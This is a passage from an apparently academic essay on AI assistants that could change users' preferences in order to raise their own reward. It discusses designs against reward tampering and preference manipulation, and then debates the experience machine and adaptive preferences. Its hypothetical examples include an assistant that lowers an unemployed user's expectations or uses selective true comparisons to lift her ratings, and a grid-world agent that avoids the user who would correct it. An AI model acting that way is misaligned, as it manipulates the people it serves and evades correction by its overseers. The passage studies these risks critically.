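The Derek example shows that judging outcomes by one fixed version of the user's preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change the user. The assistant pushes Derek into poetry because the original Derek wants it, and this turns him into someone who scores every step of his new life at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the recommendation would stay the same however miserable he became.

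One repair is to keep updating the judge. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At each step k, the agent predicts the possible futures and scores all of them by the reward function it has at that moment. In their notation, S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t identifies the reward function then in force. The agent's objective changes from

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

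An agent of this kind gains nothing by making its reward function easier to satisfy. It may still have a reason to protect its current function, because a later version of itself with a different function would undo its work. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that plans for such a change avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the squares that alter its rewards, and it collects diamonds as intended.

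This second agent is nearly the same as one that applies initial reward but starts over at each step. It would push Derek into poetry while he wanted to be a poet, and stop once he hated it. If Bob were already converted, it would keep him that way.

The guarantee that the system has no reason to influence its reward function rests on two assumptions. The first is that the function scores only the state of the world, not which reward function is in force. This fails if Mara cares about what kind of person she becomes. The second is that the function is private, which Mara's standards are not, because they affect whether she applies for jobs. An assistant that scored her future by her present standards could therefore still have a reason to change them. If shame about being unemployed made her send more applications, the assistant might try to make her more ashamed.

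### Judging by the Mara who never used the app

Natural shifts reward lets a person's judgement develop, but only as it would have without the system. Mara is therefore not held to the views she had on the day she installed the app. However, months of unemployment might have worn down her hopes even without it. The reward would then use the ratings of the contented Mara, who gives help with the job search 4.9 and being left alone 5.0. An assistant that followed those ratings would do nothing, even though this might be when Mara most needs help.

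Everitt and colleagues reach a similar design while studying reward tampering. Their agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which the designers choose because it influences the user very little. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent calculates that the user would then have corrected its rewards, so it collects diamonds.

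If the reward function is private, scores only the state of the world and carries no information about how the world will change, this agent's only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is that doing so might reveal more about the hypothetical one. Everitt and colleagues warn that even this could go badly, for instance if an agent forcefully interrogated its user. The agent also has to predict the hypothetical reward function, which requires people to form and revise their judgements the same way in the real and imagined cases.

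Another drawback is that the agent may ignore real changes of mind. Suppose an honest conversation with the assistant leads Mara to decide that she would rather train as a nurse. If she would never have considered nursing under the safe policy, the assistant would keep scoring her life by her old goal of returning to office work.

It is also unclear what a safe policy for a chatbot would be. Silence would leave Mara lonely, and bland replies would still influence her. Carroll and colleagues have the same problem, because they define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction. They accept that inaction is hard to specify in practice, and see this as a reason for more caution where it is hardest to specify.

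### Requiring every version to agree

ParetoUD gives every version of the person a veto instead of choosing one as the judge. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as highly as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among these policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

For Mara, this rules out both kinds of intervention and leaves only inaction. The Mara who wants work objects to having her expectations lowered, and the contented Mara objects to the job search because it leaves her a tenth of a point worse off. The contented Mara's veto counts even if she never comes to exist. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction will be the only option left in many domains, and suggest that it may then be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

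A less strict approach is to weigh the versions of Mara against each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, each with some weight. With the ratings above, helping with the job search scores highest as long as the Mara who wants work gets more than a sixth of the total weight.

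That is a much more sensible result than a veto over a tenth of a point, but somebody has to set the weights and keep the assistant from affecting them. If each view counted in proportion to how long Mara held it, the assistant could give the contented Mara's view more weight by changing her mind sooner.

### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematics as Bob's case. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

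Most people would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but far fewer would object to getting Diana off the couch, although Carroll and colleagues note that it may be paternalistic. Any rule that uses only the possible states, actions, transitions and rewards must recommend the same thing in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong if influencing Bob is wrong and influencing Diana is right.

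A definition of manipulation that uses only the contents of a DR-MDP must likewise count both cases as manipulation or neither. Mara's numbers could also describe a different situation. Suppose she had been a professional dancer and the job was a return to the stage after an injury, with the same small chance of success. Many people would then see lowering her expectations as kindness.

Carroll and colleagues concede that this argument depends partly on what their model leaves out, so it doesn't rule out every formal definition. A richer model could include, for example, whether the system lied or whether the person had asked for the influence. The definition would then use such facts to distinguish Bob from Diana, and someone would have to decide which facts matter. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a changed judgement should still count, such as whether the person was informed.

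Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and argue that preferences that change cannot be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They would align it with standards that the people it affects would negotiate for a good assistant. This fits the difference between the two stories quite well, because people hire a trainer partly to nudge them, but nobody asks a video feed to change their view of the world. Developers would still need a training signal for what a good assistant would do for Mara, and her rating would be at most evidence of that.

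### Limiting how judgements change

Two papers from 2026 focus more on how a person's preferences change over time. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for tending to recommend inaction, and holds that some influence is natural and unavoidable. It proposes maximising an estimate of the person's true wellbeing within limits on how the system may change that person. Besides the caps on the size and speed of preference change, one limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person would not strongly prefer to have taken another available course, judging by the preferences they end up with.

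Neither of these limits would protect Mara by itself. Once the assistant has persuaded her that careers are overrated, she may sincerely endorse what happened, as Alice did. Giving up her ambition might even reduce her inner conflict, since the ambition would no longer compete with her wish for an easy life. Most of her protection would have to come from the caps. The paper also represents beliefs separately from preferences, which could help developers distinguish a false story about Mara's old colleagues from a change in what she wants.

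Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to their old values. In their model, each person has an assistant that gradually learns the person's values and also pulls the person towards what it has learned so far. Meanwhile, the values that would suit the person's circumstances keep moving, and the person learns from experience. If we leave out the influence of other people and random exploration, their equations imply that the person ends up trailing behind by a steady distance of

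(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast the suitable values move, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person. Without an assistant, the distance is v / w. With one, the distance is twice as large if α equals λ and five times as large if α is four times λ.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of a fixed strength risks locking in outdated values, and that more adaptive alignment may be better. Their model assumes a pull towards old values, so it can show where that pull would lead but not whether real assistants exert it. Faster updating would also do little to help Mara, because her assistant earns its reward by changing her standards. A system that quickly adopted her new standards would soon treat her lowered expectations as what she wants.

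## The experience machine and whether feeling good is enough

The sixth premise in the case against Mara's assistant was that contentment without better life conditions is at most a partial improvement in her life. The best-known argument for such a premise is the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. It is aimed at hedonism, but if it works, it also defeats any other theory on which only mental states make a life go well.

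### Nozick's machine and his three reasons

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believes that everything is really happening. Every two years they come out briefly and choose the next two years' experiences from a large library. Anyone can plug in, so nobody has to stay outside to care for others. Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in for life, and expects them to refuse.

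Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the machine is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines them to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality. He notes a similar divide over psychoactive drugs, which some people see as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

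Nozick then imagines improved machines. One would turn people into whoever they wanted to be, and another, the "result machine", would produce whatever results they would have achieved. He still finds something missing, and suggests that people want to live their own lives instead of having machines live them. An AI that found Mara a job and friends without any effort from her would come close to the result machine, so his objection also applies to some assistants that do improve life conditions.

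In a second version, from 1989, people enter the machine permanently and forget having chosen it. Nozick also narrows the question to whether life in the machine would be the best life possible, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture.

### From refusing the machine to a worse life

People's refusal to enter the machine does not by itself refute a theory about what is good for them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the argument as an inference to the best explanation. With its last steps filled in from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, it runs roughly as follows:

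1. Judged only by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. Most reasonable people would still prefer reality, even when they set aside their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
5. So something other than experience makes a person's life go better, and hedonism is false.

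The thought experiment stipulates the first premise, though some philosophers question it. Ben Bramble worries that wiping someone's memory of plugging in might replace them with a different person, who would get all the benefit. The encyclopedia answers that the story implies the same person survives.

The third premise is open to the objection that people want things besides their own good. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) says she would refuse the machine because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. To rule out such motives, a critic of hedonism would have to say in advance which desires concern a person's own good. That requires a theory of wellbeing, which is what the argument was meant to help us choose.

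Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, objects that the argument moves from what Mara cares about to what makes her life go better, because both can be said to "matter" to her. Nearly everyone wants to be rich, for example, but people can live well without wealth. A critic might reply that people want money only for what it brings, whereas they want contact with reality for its own sake. Silverstein therefore imagines a world where tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave smoking for its own sake. Smoking gives them no pleasure, they neglect everything else, and they turn down a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

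The example shows that a widespread desire can be a bad guide to people's good, but not that the desire for reality is a bad guide. The smokers' craving has an obvious cause unrelated to their good, and hedonists need to find a comparable cause for people's refusal to plug in.

### Asking people who are already in the machine

Their main candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) links it to evidence that people value avoiding a loss about twice as much as making an equal gain. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for completing a survey, and only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap. Entering the machine means swapping an entire life for one that people know only from a description, so many might refuse even if they did not care about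 reality for its own sake.

One way to test this is to reverse the question. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study of undergraduates with no background in philosophy. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes the story they read. A Mr Smith visits you and explains that, because of a mix-up, your brain is in an experience machine and a computer program has produced your whole life so far. You can stay connected and forget his visit, or return to your real life. De Brigard varied what the students learned about the real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the first three results below, and Ross describes the last, from a follow-up.

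| What Mr Smith says about the real life | Share who chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like your life so far | 41% |

If people chiefly valued reality, nearly everyone should have chosen the real life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people hold on to the life they know, whether or not it is real. His restatement, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), also mentions risk aversion.

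The study is too small to support much. Each group had about 24 students, so the gap between Monaco and no information is a single person. The encyclopedia cites the 13 per cent as the effect of reversing the question, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which the real life is also much worse. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the question makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias.

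Hawkins also objects that the students were deciding whether to keep a life with ordinary ups and downs, whereas Nozick's machine offers the best experiences possible. Their answers suggest that many people do not find a simulated life terrible, but someone can think that and still deny that such a life is the best one.

### Removing the distractions

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) presents a version of the thought experiment meant to favour neither side. Weijers gave different scenarios to first-year philosophy and marketing students. With Nozick's original, 66 of 79 students preferred reality. In the new version, students advised a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. They were asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects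 on anyone else and assuming that the machines always work. About 55 per cent chose the machine.

Support for the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to Boris's half-and-half history. Even if the last two changes work entirely by reducing status quo bias, that bias explains 24 of the 40 points, a large share but not all of the increase.

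Some people also fail to imagine the case as Nozick describes it. The encyclopedia reports that 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored one of his stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers counted another 10 per cent as imagining things that were not in the story, including some who found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia reasonably disputes this classification, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

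In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophical training protects people from misimagining the case, and found evidence that it does not. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople had done so in one of these ways. One philosopher could not set aside duties to a husband and son, although the scenario requires it.

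Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard's study, thinks much of the apparent bias is a reasonable wish to keep particular people and places. Weijers's later survey gives this some support. In an online sample of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. A separate group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent would accept. So for many people, reality is worth much less without the people they know. By that reasoning, Mara, who sees nobody, would give up less by plugging in than most people in these surveys.

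Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. While 29 per cent of their participants would enter the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasurable experiences, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their overall functioning. According to the encyclopedia, the pleasure pill differs from Nozick's case because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. This makes it a better model of a soothing assistant than the machine is.

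### What hedonists can explain away

When people judge life in the machine to be worse, they may be applying a standard other than wellbeing. Silverstein suggests that such a life may strike them as ugly, or as a failure to develop human abilities, without being bad for the person who lives it. James Griffin answered this kind of suggestion by saying that he wants contact with reality because it would make his own life better. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate judgements about wellbeing from these other judgements reliably enough to be sure.

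Silverstein also traces the desire for reality to people's tendency to want whatever has made them happy in the past, and eventually to want it for its own sake. Contact with reality has usually helped people to be happy, so they could come to value it even if only happiness were good for them. The encyclopedia objects that this requires people to be motivated by pleasure alone, and that refusing the machine is evidence that they aren't. But Silverstein explicitly needs only the weaker claim that happiness plays a large part in forming desires. Because his account explains why people would want contact with reality whether or not it was good for them, it weakens one piece of evidence against hedonism but provides none in its favour.

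Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, proposed a version of the thought experiment that avoids many of these difficulties. In Hawkins's retelling, Molly lives an excellent life in the real world until she is 100. Scientists connect her twin, Polly, at birth to a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences for just as long. Nobody has to choose the machine or give anything up for it, and readers don't have to wonder whether it will work. A hedonist has to say that the two lives were equally good for the people who lived them, and many readers find that hard to accept.

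Rowland told 81 online survey participants that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. The survey had no option for calling the two lives equally good, which the encyclopedia calls a severe flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

Another objection in the encyclopedia is the "freebie problem", from which Weijers and Nicholls take their title. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to choose the real life, because they lose nothing by it and it might be better. Choosing it therefore doesn't show that they give reality much weight. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real life like Molly's helps other people, so readers may be counting its moral value as part of its value to her.

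These replies leave Nozick's argument much weaker than its reputation suggests. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists take the surveys to show that there is no widespread intuition against their view. But the surveys do not support hedonism either, because, as Rowland points out, people's answers fit a mixed view in which contact with reality is good for people in itself but pleasure counts for more. That would explain why 87 per cent of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison while only half preferred it to Monaco.

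Kelly Inglis's 2021 study at a Chinese university is a further problem for a purely hedonist reading. In her scenario, everyone in the world is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure. Unlike Nozick's machine, it doesn't simulate a world, so it is closer to wireheading. Only 5.3 per cent of participants thought this a good future to aim for. Some may have been judging the fate of humanity or reacting to the machine's similarity to a drug like heroin, so the result is weaker evidence about what is good for one person.

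Developers can use the freebie argument without settling any of this. If two assistants would leave Mara equally content, now and later, and one of them would also help her find work, developers should prefer that one even if they are nearly certain that hedonism is true. The choice of theory matters only when improving her life would make her somewhat less content.

### How a soothing assistant differs from the tank

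Suppose Mara's assistant never lies to her. When she brings up work, it listens and then turns the conversation to her cooking or the book she is reading. After two months her situation bothers her less, although she knows exactly what it is.

People enter Nozick's machine knowing what it will do. Mara agreed to talk to an app, but nobody asked whether she wanted to mind less about being unemployed. In this respect her position is worse, and closer to the one De Brigard asked students to imagine, in which they were in the machine by mistake. She can close the app whenever she likes, but that protects her only if she notices what it is doing.

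The two cases also differ in that someone in the tank is wrong about almost everything in their life, while Mara has no false beliefs about hers. Hawkins distinguishes two reasons why Polly's life might be worse than Molly's, which are that Polly doesn't know the truth about her life and that the facts are not as she wants them to be. If only ignorance matters, the objection doesn't apply to Mara's assistant. If the facts matter, Mara still lacks the job and friends she wants, but she lacked them before she installed the app. As long as she still wants them, minding less doesn't change how far her life is from what she wants. If the assistant falsely told her that her old colleagues often ask after her, she would be more like the deceived businessman, a standard example of someone whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him.

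Nozick's tank replaces all of a person's experiences for life. He accepts that pleasures from the machine could be fine in small doses, and that time in it might even change someone in ways that help them afterwards. An hour of pleasant conversation in the evening is clearly a small dose, but a change in how much Mara minds being unemployed is harder to call one, because it stays with her all day.

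Finally, Mara can still act on her real life. She can apply for a job tomorrow, which nobody in the tank can do. But her rent is still due and her savings are still shrinking. Nozick's machine guarantees good experiences whatever happens outside it, and the assistant can't. A hedonist who would recommend the machine because of that guarantee has less reason to recommend the assistant.

Nozick's reasons for refusing therefore apply only partly to Mara. The assistant does not give her a fake experience of working, so his point about doing things matters only if feeling calmer leads her to do less. She is also still a definite person, with her own humour and temper. But she may be becoming less ambitious than she wanted to be, and unlike a user of Nozick's transformation machine, she didn't choose the change. The demand for contact with reality hardly applies if it means having true beliefs.

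In 1989, however, Nozick wrote that people want more than true beliefs: they also want their important emotions to fit the facts, and a life to which happiness is a fitting response. Of his objections, this one applies best to an honest but soothing assistant. Whether it applies in Mara's case depends on how much unhappiness her situation warrants. If she used to lie awake every night over a short gap between jobs, minding it less could bring her feelings closer to the facts.

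### What a hedonist should say about induced contentment

For a hedonist, induced contentment is no loss in itself, and Mara is better off to the extent that she really feels better, whatever her rating. But even a real improvement in her feelings has to be compared with what else could have happened. Silverstein treats wellbeing over a period as the total of the person's wellbeing at each moment:

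W = ∫ h(t) dt

For a hedonist, h(t) is how good the person feels at time t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soothing conversations make Mara feel 1 point better for 90 days, a total of 90. Job help makes her feel 0.5 points worse for 60 days and, if it succeeds, 1 point better for the next 300. If its chance of success is p, its expected total is 300p − 30, so it is better than soothing when p is above 40 per cent. If the soothing wore off after 30 days, p would only need to be above 20 per cent.

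A hedonist can criticise induced contentment because it fades, or because it replaces something that would have made Mara happier. Neither criticism applies if the contentment lasts and she keeps looking for work. If she is very unlikely to find any, a hedonist should favour soothing her. Hedonists can also treat Mara's consent as a safeguard, since she may know better than the developers what will make her happy, but they don't see a lack of consent as bad in itself.

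They can also object on behalf of other people. Hedonism about wellbeing concerns only what is good for Mara, but a utilitarian who accepts it counts everyone's happiness. According to the encyclopedia, such a utilitarian should normally stay out of the experience machine, because persuading two other people to enter would produce more happiness than entering alone. If Mara's sister were working extra shifts to pay Mara's rent, a utilitarian could fault the assistant for making Mara comfortable with the arrangement, while still agreeing that Mara was better off.

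## Adaptive preferences and becoming content with less

An adaptive preference is a preference or standard that a person has lowered to fit what seems available. Economists and philosophers who study poverty discuss people who know their circumstances well and have become content with them anyway, unlike people in Nozick's tank, who are content because they have lost touch with theirs. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. The writers who made the idea famous object to different things about this contentment, and their objections don't all apply to Mara.

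### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the aim is to satisfy everyone's wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. Elster replies that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference cannot justify keeping them from him.

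This objection is to how the preference came about. The fox's preference changes through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person recognises that some options are closed and deliberately shapes their wants to suit the rest, as the Stoics recommended. If Mara decided after a year of rejections to stop wanting office work, that would be character planning, and Elster would not consider it a threat to her autonomy.

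In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds it hard to distinguish adaptive preference formation from character planning. Both have causes, and both start from a belief about what is possible. The difference can't just be whether people are aware of forming the preference, since they rarely form a desire for food or sleep consciously, and nobody thinks the worse of those desires. Another suggestion is that character planning follows a person's preferences about their own preferences. Against this, Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who strongly wants not to wash the dishes but also strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Suppressing the first desire to satisfy the second would hardly make her more autonomous.

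Colburn himself argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that their explanation must stay hidden from the person who has them. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because he couldn't reach them.

Mara's case may fall outside Elster's category because, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes in *Women and Human Development*, he separates adaptive preferences from desires that someone else deliberately induces. Colburn's criterion can cover both, and it suggests a test. Suppose Mara learned that her assistant kept mentioning people worse off than her because doing so had raised its reward. If she still thought the comparison fair, her new standard would not depend on ignorance of its origin. If she felt tricked and went back to her old standard, it probably did depend on that ignorance.

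### Satisfaction as poor evidence

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has been made satisfied by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He rejects the idea that this person is doing well just because they are happy. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only thing that is. He also distinguishes being happy from judging what is valuable, since someone can learn to be happy without a thing they still value.

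A second objection is that people's desires don't always reflect what they value. Sen thinks desires are some evidence of what people value, but that hardship weakens people's desires. People who expect disappointment stop wanting things that better-off people want with confidence. His examples include "the broken unemployed". If Mara no longer wants a job, she may have stopped valuing work or stopped hoping for it.

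The distortion matters most in comparisons between people. Nussbaum reports one of Sen's examples, a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A system rewarded for reducing such complaints could gain up to 45.6 percentage points by helping the widowers but at most 2.5 by helping the widows. However, the figures don't show how much of the gap came from low expectations. Some widows may have known they were ill but seen no point in telling an interviewer.

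### Which losses people should not have to accept

Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought nothing would change. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to question how they lived. Afterwards they were much less content, and demanded that the local government provide clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

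Nussbaum thinks Elster's account is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because the fox once wanted the grapes, whereas many deprived women grow up never wanting what they lack. It is too broad because giving up an impossible wish is often sensible. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Few people regret such changes, even though they look just like the fox's.

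On this view, Jayamma differs from the failed opera singer in what she has adapted to lacking, because people have a right to it and nobody has a right to be a great singer. Telling the cases apart therefore requires an account of which goods are central to a human life, and Nussbaum supplies a list that includes health and bodily integrity. She is asking what a constitution should guarantee, so on her argument Mara has a stronger claim to fair treatment from employers than to any particular career. Nussbaum also takes people's own views into account, and counts it in the programme's favour that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back.

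Some hedonists can accept part of this. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, describes a version of the theory in which how much enjoyment adds to a person's wellbeing depends partly on the worth of what they enjoy. Mara's contentment would then add to her wellbeing whatever its source, but it would add more if she were enjoying something worthwhile.

### Objections to doubting contented people

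The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. He resists the idea that a person's talents determine which of her desires are worthy, even when a critic might say she is wasting her life by aiming very low to avoid frustration. He concedes that the test needs more work, because people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, and requiring them to know everything relevant would be asking too much. The test is also harder to apply to Mara, because she may do much of her reflecting in conversation with the assistant.

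Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, warns against treating deprived people as unable to judge their own lives. A woman who accepts less food than her husband may know this is unfair but accept it because she depends on his family. Jayamma's silence could be similar, since protest would have taken effort and probably gained her nothing. Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly, as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect the person to change in better ones. She wants outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive to check with the people concerned.

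That seems the right starting point with Mara. If she has stopped complaining, she may have decided that complaining doesn't work, and a realistic job lead would do more for her than trying to correct her values. Some critics of Nussbaum likewise think that the women in Andhra Pradesh never preferred dirty water and mainly needed to learn what else they could have.

Disabled people's accounts of their lives are a harder case for anyone who distrusts contentment. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that 54 per cent of the people with serious, lasting disabilities they interviewed called their quality of life good or excellent, far more than outsiders tend to expect. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing such answers as adaptation is circular, because we have reason to discount them only if we already believe that disability makes life worse.

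Measurements of mood give some support to what disabled and ill people say about their lives. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues compared kidney dialysis patients with healthy people, who all recorded their moods on handheld computers for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, though healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. However, Richard Lucas found in two large panel studies that people who became disabled reported lasting falls in life satisfaction. These findings can both be true, because someone may lose a good deal by becoming disabled and still live much better than a stranger would guess. So when a person in apparently bad conditions gives a high rating, the observer may be misjudging the conditions.

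### Asking for less or valuing something else

Suppose Mara takes up cooking while she is unemployed. In one version, she tells herself that jobs like her old one were never worth having. In another, she comes to love cooking, gets good at it, and would keep it up if she went back to work. She might rate her life a 7 in either case, but in the first she has merely lowered a standard, while in the second she has learnt to appreciate something and need not think any less of work.

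Elster's discussion of adaptation offers two ways to tell these apart. The first is reversibility. According to Nussbaum's summary, he expects changes that come from learning and experience to last, while adaptive preferences tend to shift again with circumstances, as when someone prefers the city while in the city and the country while in the country. If a suitable job came up and Mara suddenly wanted it, her earlier indifference was probably sour grapes. The second is freedom. If she is free to take or refuse a job, necessity cannot explain her choice, so her contentment without work would be more convincing after she had turned down a decent offer. Neither test is conclusive. After months of rejection, for example, someone might refuse a good job out of fear.

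*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes an error in reasoning in which a person keeps the same reason for a preference but changes what that reason means. Mara might keep saying that a good life includes company but start counting an evening with the app as company. Asking whether she still values company would then miss the change.

The two kinds of change can also occur together. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company. She now sincerely prefers a less powerful role and may well find things to value in it. Colburn allows that interfering at this point might only make things worse, but he thinks we can still ask whether her life would have gone better in a fairer workplace.

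### Three reasons a score can rise when conditions do not change

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after circumstances change. A person's ratings may also change because they have started using the rating scale differently, which health researchers call response shift. That term often covers changes in values too, but these should be considered separately, because someone whose values have changed may have good reasons for a new answer.

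| What changes | What Mara might say | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings (hedonic adaptation) | "I've stopped waking up upset" | Ask about her mood at random moments, over many months |
| Her use of the scale (response shift) | "I'd call this a 7 now" | Have her re-rate her past life, or rate the same invented lives twice |
| Her values | "Work matters less to me than it did" | Have her choose between lives, or say what she would give up for a job |

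Hedonic adaptation is the easiest to measure, but only with measurements from before the change. In the best-known study, published in 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, present happiness averaged 4.0 for the winners, 3.0 for the accident victims and 3.8 for a comparison group. The researchers hadn't surveyed anyone before the win or the accident, so the study couldn't show how far anyone had adapted.

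Studies that follow people over time suggest that they adapt only partly to unemployment. Lucas and colleagues tracked more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years and found that life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs, then recovered only partly, even among those who found work again. If an assistant returned Mara to her old rating while she was still unemployed, it would produce a recovery that often doesn't happen with time alone.

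To detect a change in how Mara uses the scale, researchers could use what they call a then-test. Suppose she rated her life 4 in April and 7 in June. In June they ask her to rate her life in April again, and this time she gives it a 6. The rise of 3 points then splits into two parts:

7 − 4 = (7 − 6) + (6 − 4) = 1 + 2

By her present standard, her life has improved by 1 point, and the other 2 points come from the change in her standard. This assumes that she remembers April accurately, which is doubtful if the assistant has spent two months helping her reinterpret it. Researchers can avoid relying on her memory by asking her in both months to rate the life of the same invented person, say an unemployed man with no friends. If her rating goes from 3 to 5, her scale has probably moved by about 2 points, provided she reads the description the same way both times and judges his life and her own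 by the same standard.

Neither method shows whether Mara is using the numbers differently or expects less from life. Asking her about choices helps. Sen describes someone who ranks every set of goods the same way in two periods but gets less satisfaction from each set in the second. That person can then have a set of goods they rank higher and still be less satisfied. Mara could be the reverse. In June she might feel better about life both with and without work but still rank life with work higher. If she would give up most of her free time for a job, she still values having one.

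A change in her values can raise her rating just as much. Say she scores her working life 1, her company 2 and her home life 8. If she gives all three equal weight, the average is 3.7. If home life comes to count for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, the average is 6.7. She would round these to 4 and 7, so her assistant would earn the same 3 points. The rating would not show whether she had learnt something or given up.

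### True comparisons with people worse off

Now suppose the assistant teaches Mara to compare herself with people who have less. When she mentions her sister, who is a doctor, it tells her about people who have lost their homes as well as their jobs. As a rough model, let

rating = 5 + (her life conditions − those of the people she compares herself with)

If her own conditions score 3, she rates her life 4 when she compares herself with her sister and old colleagues, whose conditions average 4, and 7 when she compares herself with people whose conditions average 1.

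Everything the assistant says may be true, so a check for false statements would find nothing. Mara may end up calmer and sincerely grateful for the new perspective. Her gratitude might even be justified, since comparing herself only with a doctor was never very sensible, and no fact determines which group she should compare herself with. To detect the tactic, developers would have to look at which true stories the assistant chooses, such as whether it ever mentions people in her position who found work.

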